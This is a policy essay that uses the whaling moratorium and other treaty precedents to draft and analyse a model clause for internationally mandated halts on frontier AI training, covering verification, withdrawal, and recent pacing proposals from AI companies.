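In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Estimates of many whale populations were poor, and the IWC had set limits too high for decades. The members promised to review the ban using the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. But the ban had no expiry date, and changing it required three-quarters of the votes cast.

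The IWC's scientists had assessed only some stocks by 1990. They then designed a formula for setting safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses only past catches and estimates of current numbers, allows no whaling from a stock below 54 per cent of its original size, and lowers the catch when the estimates are uncertain. In 1993 the IWC declined to adopt the formula, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest. Members accepted it the next year but would not use it until they had agreed on inspectors and observers. Talks on that collapsed in 2006, and the commercial catch limits are still zero.

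Supporters call the moratorium a success because it ended most commercial whaling and gave whales time to recover. In 2019 Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had grown from a few hundred to about 25,000. The moratorium deserves only part of the credit, because the IWC had banned hunting of southern humpbacks in 1963. Supporters also have good reason to insist on inspectors. Soviet fleets had secretly killed more than 100,000 whales, and even a sound formula for setting catch limits would have been useless without reliable catch figures.

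Whaling countries see the moratorium as a broken bargain. They were told it would last until scientists knew enough to set safe catch limits. Scientists later produced a method for setting them, but opponents of whaling kept the ban, and many of them now openly oppose commercial whaling on principle. In 2018 the IWC declared, by 40 votes to 27, that commercial whaling was no longer necessary.

Norway had objected to the ban in time, so under the treaty it was never bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the ICJ ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify, but Japan began a new one the next year and also continued research whaling in the North Pacific. It left the IWC in 2019 and resumed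 commercial whaling in its own waters.

The ban protected whales but also outlasted the reason the whaling commission's members had given for it. Its drafters set a date for the scientific assessment but didn't specify what would follow from it, so just over a quarter of the votes was enough to keep the ban, whatever the scientists found. A government deciding whether to accept a temporary halt to AI training would have reason to consider this precedent.

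### A model clause

A halt clause could combine parts that states have already tried elsewhere. In the version below, "inspectors" are the staff of a technical body that the parties set up.

1. This clause applies to every training run above the compute limit in the annex, whatever its purpose, and to further training of existing models above a lower limit.
2. Inspectors shall order a halt if a model reaches a danger level listed in the annex, for example by breaking out of its assigned computers, or if a developer denies them access. They may rely on evidence about an earlier model trained by similar methods.
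3. Inspectors must have plausible indications of serious or irreversible harm, supported by research or incidents that concern this kind of model. They need not show that the harm is probable.
4. An order takes effect at once. The parties may cancel it within 30 days by a two-thirds majority, if they give scientific reasons and weigh the costs of the halt against its benefits.
5. A run already under way stops at its next saved copy, which the developer stores under guard. Companies may go on running approved models.
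6. The developer shall give inspectors the information they need, and the parties shall pay for independent research into the danger.
7. Inspectors shall report on that research within three months.
8. The order lapses after six months unless a majority of the parties renews it. If the developer has withheld evidence, the order continues until the developer produces it.
9. No party may exempt itself from an order. A party may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice and must accept inspections until then.

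### What the clause would cover

The clause has no exemption based on purpose, in response to Japan's use of the research exemption for whaling. A laboratory could describe almost any training run as research. Without such an exemption, the clause would also stop some harmless work. MIRI's draft would let the technical body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and negotiators would probably insist on something similar. Each exemption would need its own inspections.

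A compute limit restricts a method and not the harm, which is the weakness Judge Weeramantry saw in the nuclear tests case. Developers who found more efficient algorithms could reach the same capability with less compute and stay under the limit. The parties could borrow MIRI's solution, which lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, before the governments decide.

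The right level for the limit is also disputed. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models speed up work on their successors. A country that broke an agreement with a high limit would therefore need less time to reach dangerous capabilities. A low limit would leave more time to detect a violation, but would forbid more training that is useful.

The trigger in the second paragraph comes from fisheries, where states choose a danger level before anyone has a season's income at stake. Listing dangers beforehand makes it harder to explain one away later, but the list may omit a danger nobody foresaw. The clause also takes effect only after some sign of trouble, and a model could do serious harm in the run that first revealed the danger. MIRI's outright ban is meant to prevent this.

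The standard of evidence takes the phrase "plausible indications" from the 2011 seabed opinion and the requirement that the evidence concern the kind of model in question from the hormones case. The phrase keeps the standard well below proof. The requirement prevents a halt based on general alarm about AI, but it could also delay action against a new kind of model with no close predecessor.

### Who would decide

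The first time the formula used by ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, produced a cut in the western bluefin limit, its members set the limit higher than the formula's result. The clause therefore lets the inspectors' order stand unless a large majority of governments votes to overturn it. The International Seabed Authority's Council has a similar voting rule, though there it favours mining. The requirement to give scientific reasons comes from the antibiotics judgment, and the requirement to weigh costs comes from the sandeel ruling.

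These rules would give international officials power over some of the world's most valuable companies. MIRI's draft would instead let the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions. The veto would make it easier for both countries to join, but it would also let either one cancel a halt at one of its own companies. Negotiators might have to allow a veto over confirming a long halt but not over the first 30 days.

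The maritime chamber's order to Ghana is only a partial model for training runs already under way, because it let existing work continue, and an existing run may be the source of the danger. Stopping a run is cheaper than abandoning a well, because developers regularly save copies of the model during training and can resume from one. Those copies could be stolen, so the clause requires them to be guarded.

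A halt on training could still let companies use their computers to run existing AI systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, would allow this on the ground that these systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If more dangerous models existed, governments would also have to monitor how companies ran them.

### Research, review and expiry

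The clause takes the duty to gather evidence and report on it from Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, but splits that duty between the company and governments. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only under a confidentiality agreement, an arrangement that would not satisfy the sixth paragraph. Companies will worry about their trade secrets, but MIRI's draft would let inspectors examine code and data only at the training site, without taking any away.

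During a halt, researchers could not answer some questions about how a model behaves in training, because doing so requires training one, just as some effects of deep-sea mining can be studied only by mining. Inspectors could permit experiments below the compute limit, though the results might not hold for larger models.

States have tried two defaults for a ban that reaches its review date. The whaling ban continues until three-quarters of those voting agree to change it, while the Central Arctic fishing ban renews unless a single party objects. The clause instead lets a halt lapse unless a majority renews it. This suits a halt based on a particular finding, because such findings can change quickly. OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking abilities went from preliminary to firm in about two weeks. The clause also assures a hesitant government that a six-month order cannot become permanent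 by default.

Under this default, a developer could wait for the order to expire while governments argued. The exception for withheld evidence, adapted from Weeramantry's dissent, removes the most obvious way to benefit from delay, but it does not help if nobody has the answer. Supporters of a default ban will say that where extinction is possible, uncertainty after six months should count in favour of a longer halt. The clause leaves that judgement to a majority vote.

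### Objections and withdrawal

The whaling treaty let a country exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it. This right kept Norway in the International Whaling Commission, where other members could at least question its catches, but it also meant that the ban on commercial whaling bound only countries willing to obey it. An AI agreement could not include such a right, because one exempt developer could train the model that the others had agreed not to train. Without a right to object, however, some governments will refuse to join.

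Miotti's treaty would let a state withdraw after six months' notice, and MIRI's after 12. A training run can take three months or more, so a shorter notice period gives the other parties little time to respond. Under MIRI's draft, they could also use the notice period to make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Few governments would sign a treaty that let others take away their chips if they left, so the model clause requires only continued inspections.

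### Countries that stay out or hide their training

None of these provisions would restrain a country outside the agreement. The ISA already has this problem with American seabed licensing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, estimate in a 2026 conference version that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years.

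Governments would also need to make sure that nobody was cheating. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that one party might want to check about another, including the properties of a training run, test results and the amount of compute used. Most proposals start with the chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Under MIRI's draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

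Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade everyone that they were doing something else. The argument is strong when applied to today's large runs, but it weakens as algorithms improve, and Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres, whose results a country could then use to train models in secret too.

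Under MIRI's draft, countries that refuse to join would first face trade restrictions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities. This is the legally weakest part of the draft. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from a state that has not joined it. A government might claim self-defence against a superintelligence project, but it would have to stretch the meaning of "armed attack" to include a computation that had not yet harmed anyone.

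The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are not currently seeking a halt. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Nautilus reported later in the autumn that both countries had refused to slow AI through regulation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two countries to use their existing dialogue on AI to prepare guidelines and verification measures.

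### What the developers now offer

The companies have gone further than the governments, though none has agreed to let an outside body stop its training. According to a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training under strict conditions. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

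In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that he was not asking for a halt, and that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports keeping advanced chips from China, which may preserve an American lead. But the drafts above need China's cooperation, and Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

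On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for American legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic says no incident caused the delay and that it will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Smaller research runs continue.

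Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The waiting period is a small halt by default, because it starts without any finding of danger and ends on a fixed date. It restricts one use of a finished model and does not stop the next training run.

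The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer wholly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the new promise amounted to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison depends on the edge being close, and experts disagree about whether it is. But his complaint about scale is fair, since 14 days is short even compared with a single training run.

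Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed with Amodei in September that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Hours after the November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Inspectors would find such limits much harder to check than a count of operations, because they would have to measure intelligence beyond the human level. OpenAI's own safety rules also allow it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours. Voluntary pauses are fragile for the same reason, and a company might prefer a rule that also bound its rivals.

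MIRI suggests that the United States and China work toward its draft agreement in stages, because it does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking the chips within their own borders. They would then notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training while testing verification methods together. The early steps require neither country to stop anything, and they would produce the chip records that a halt clause needs.
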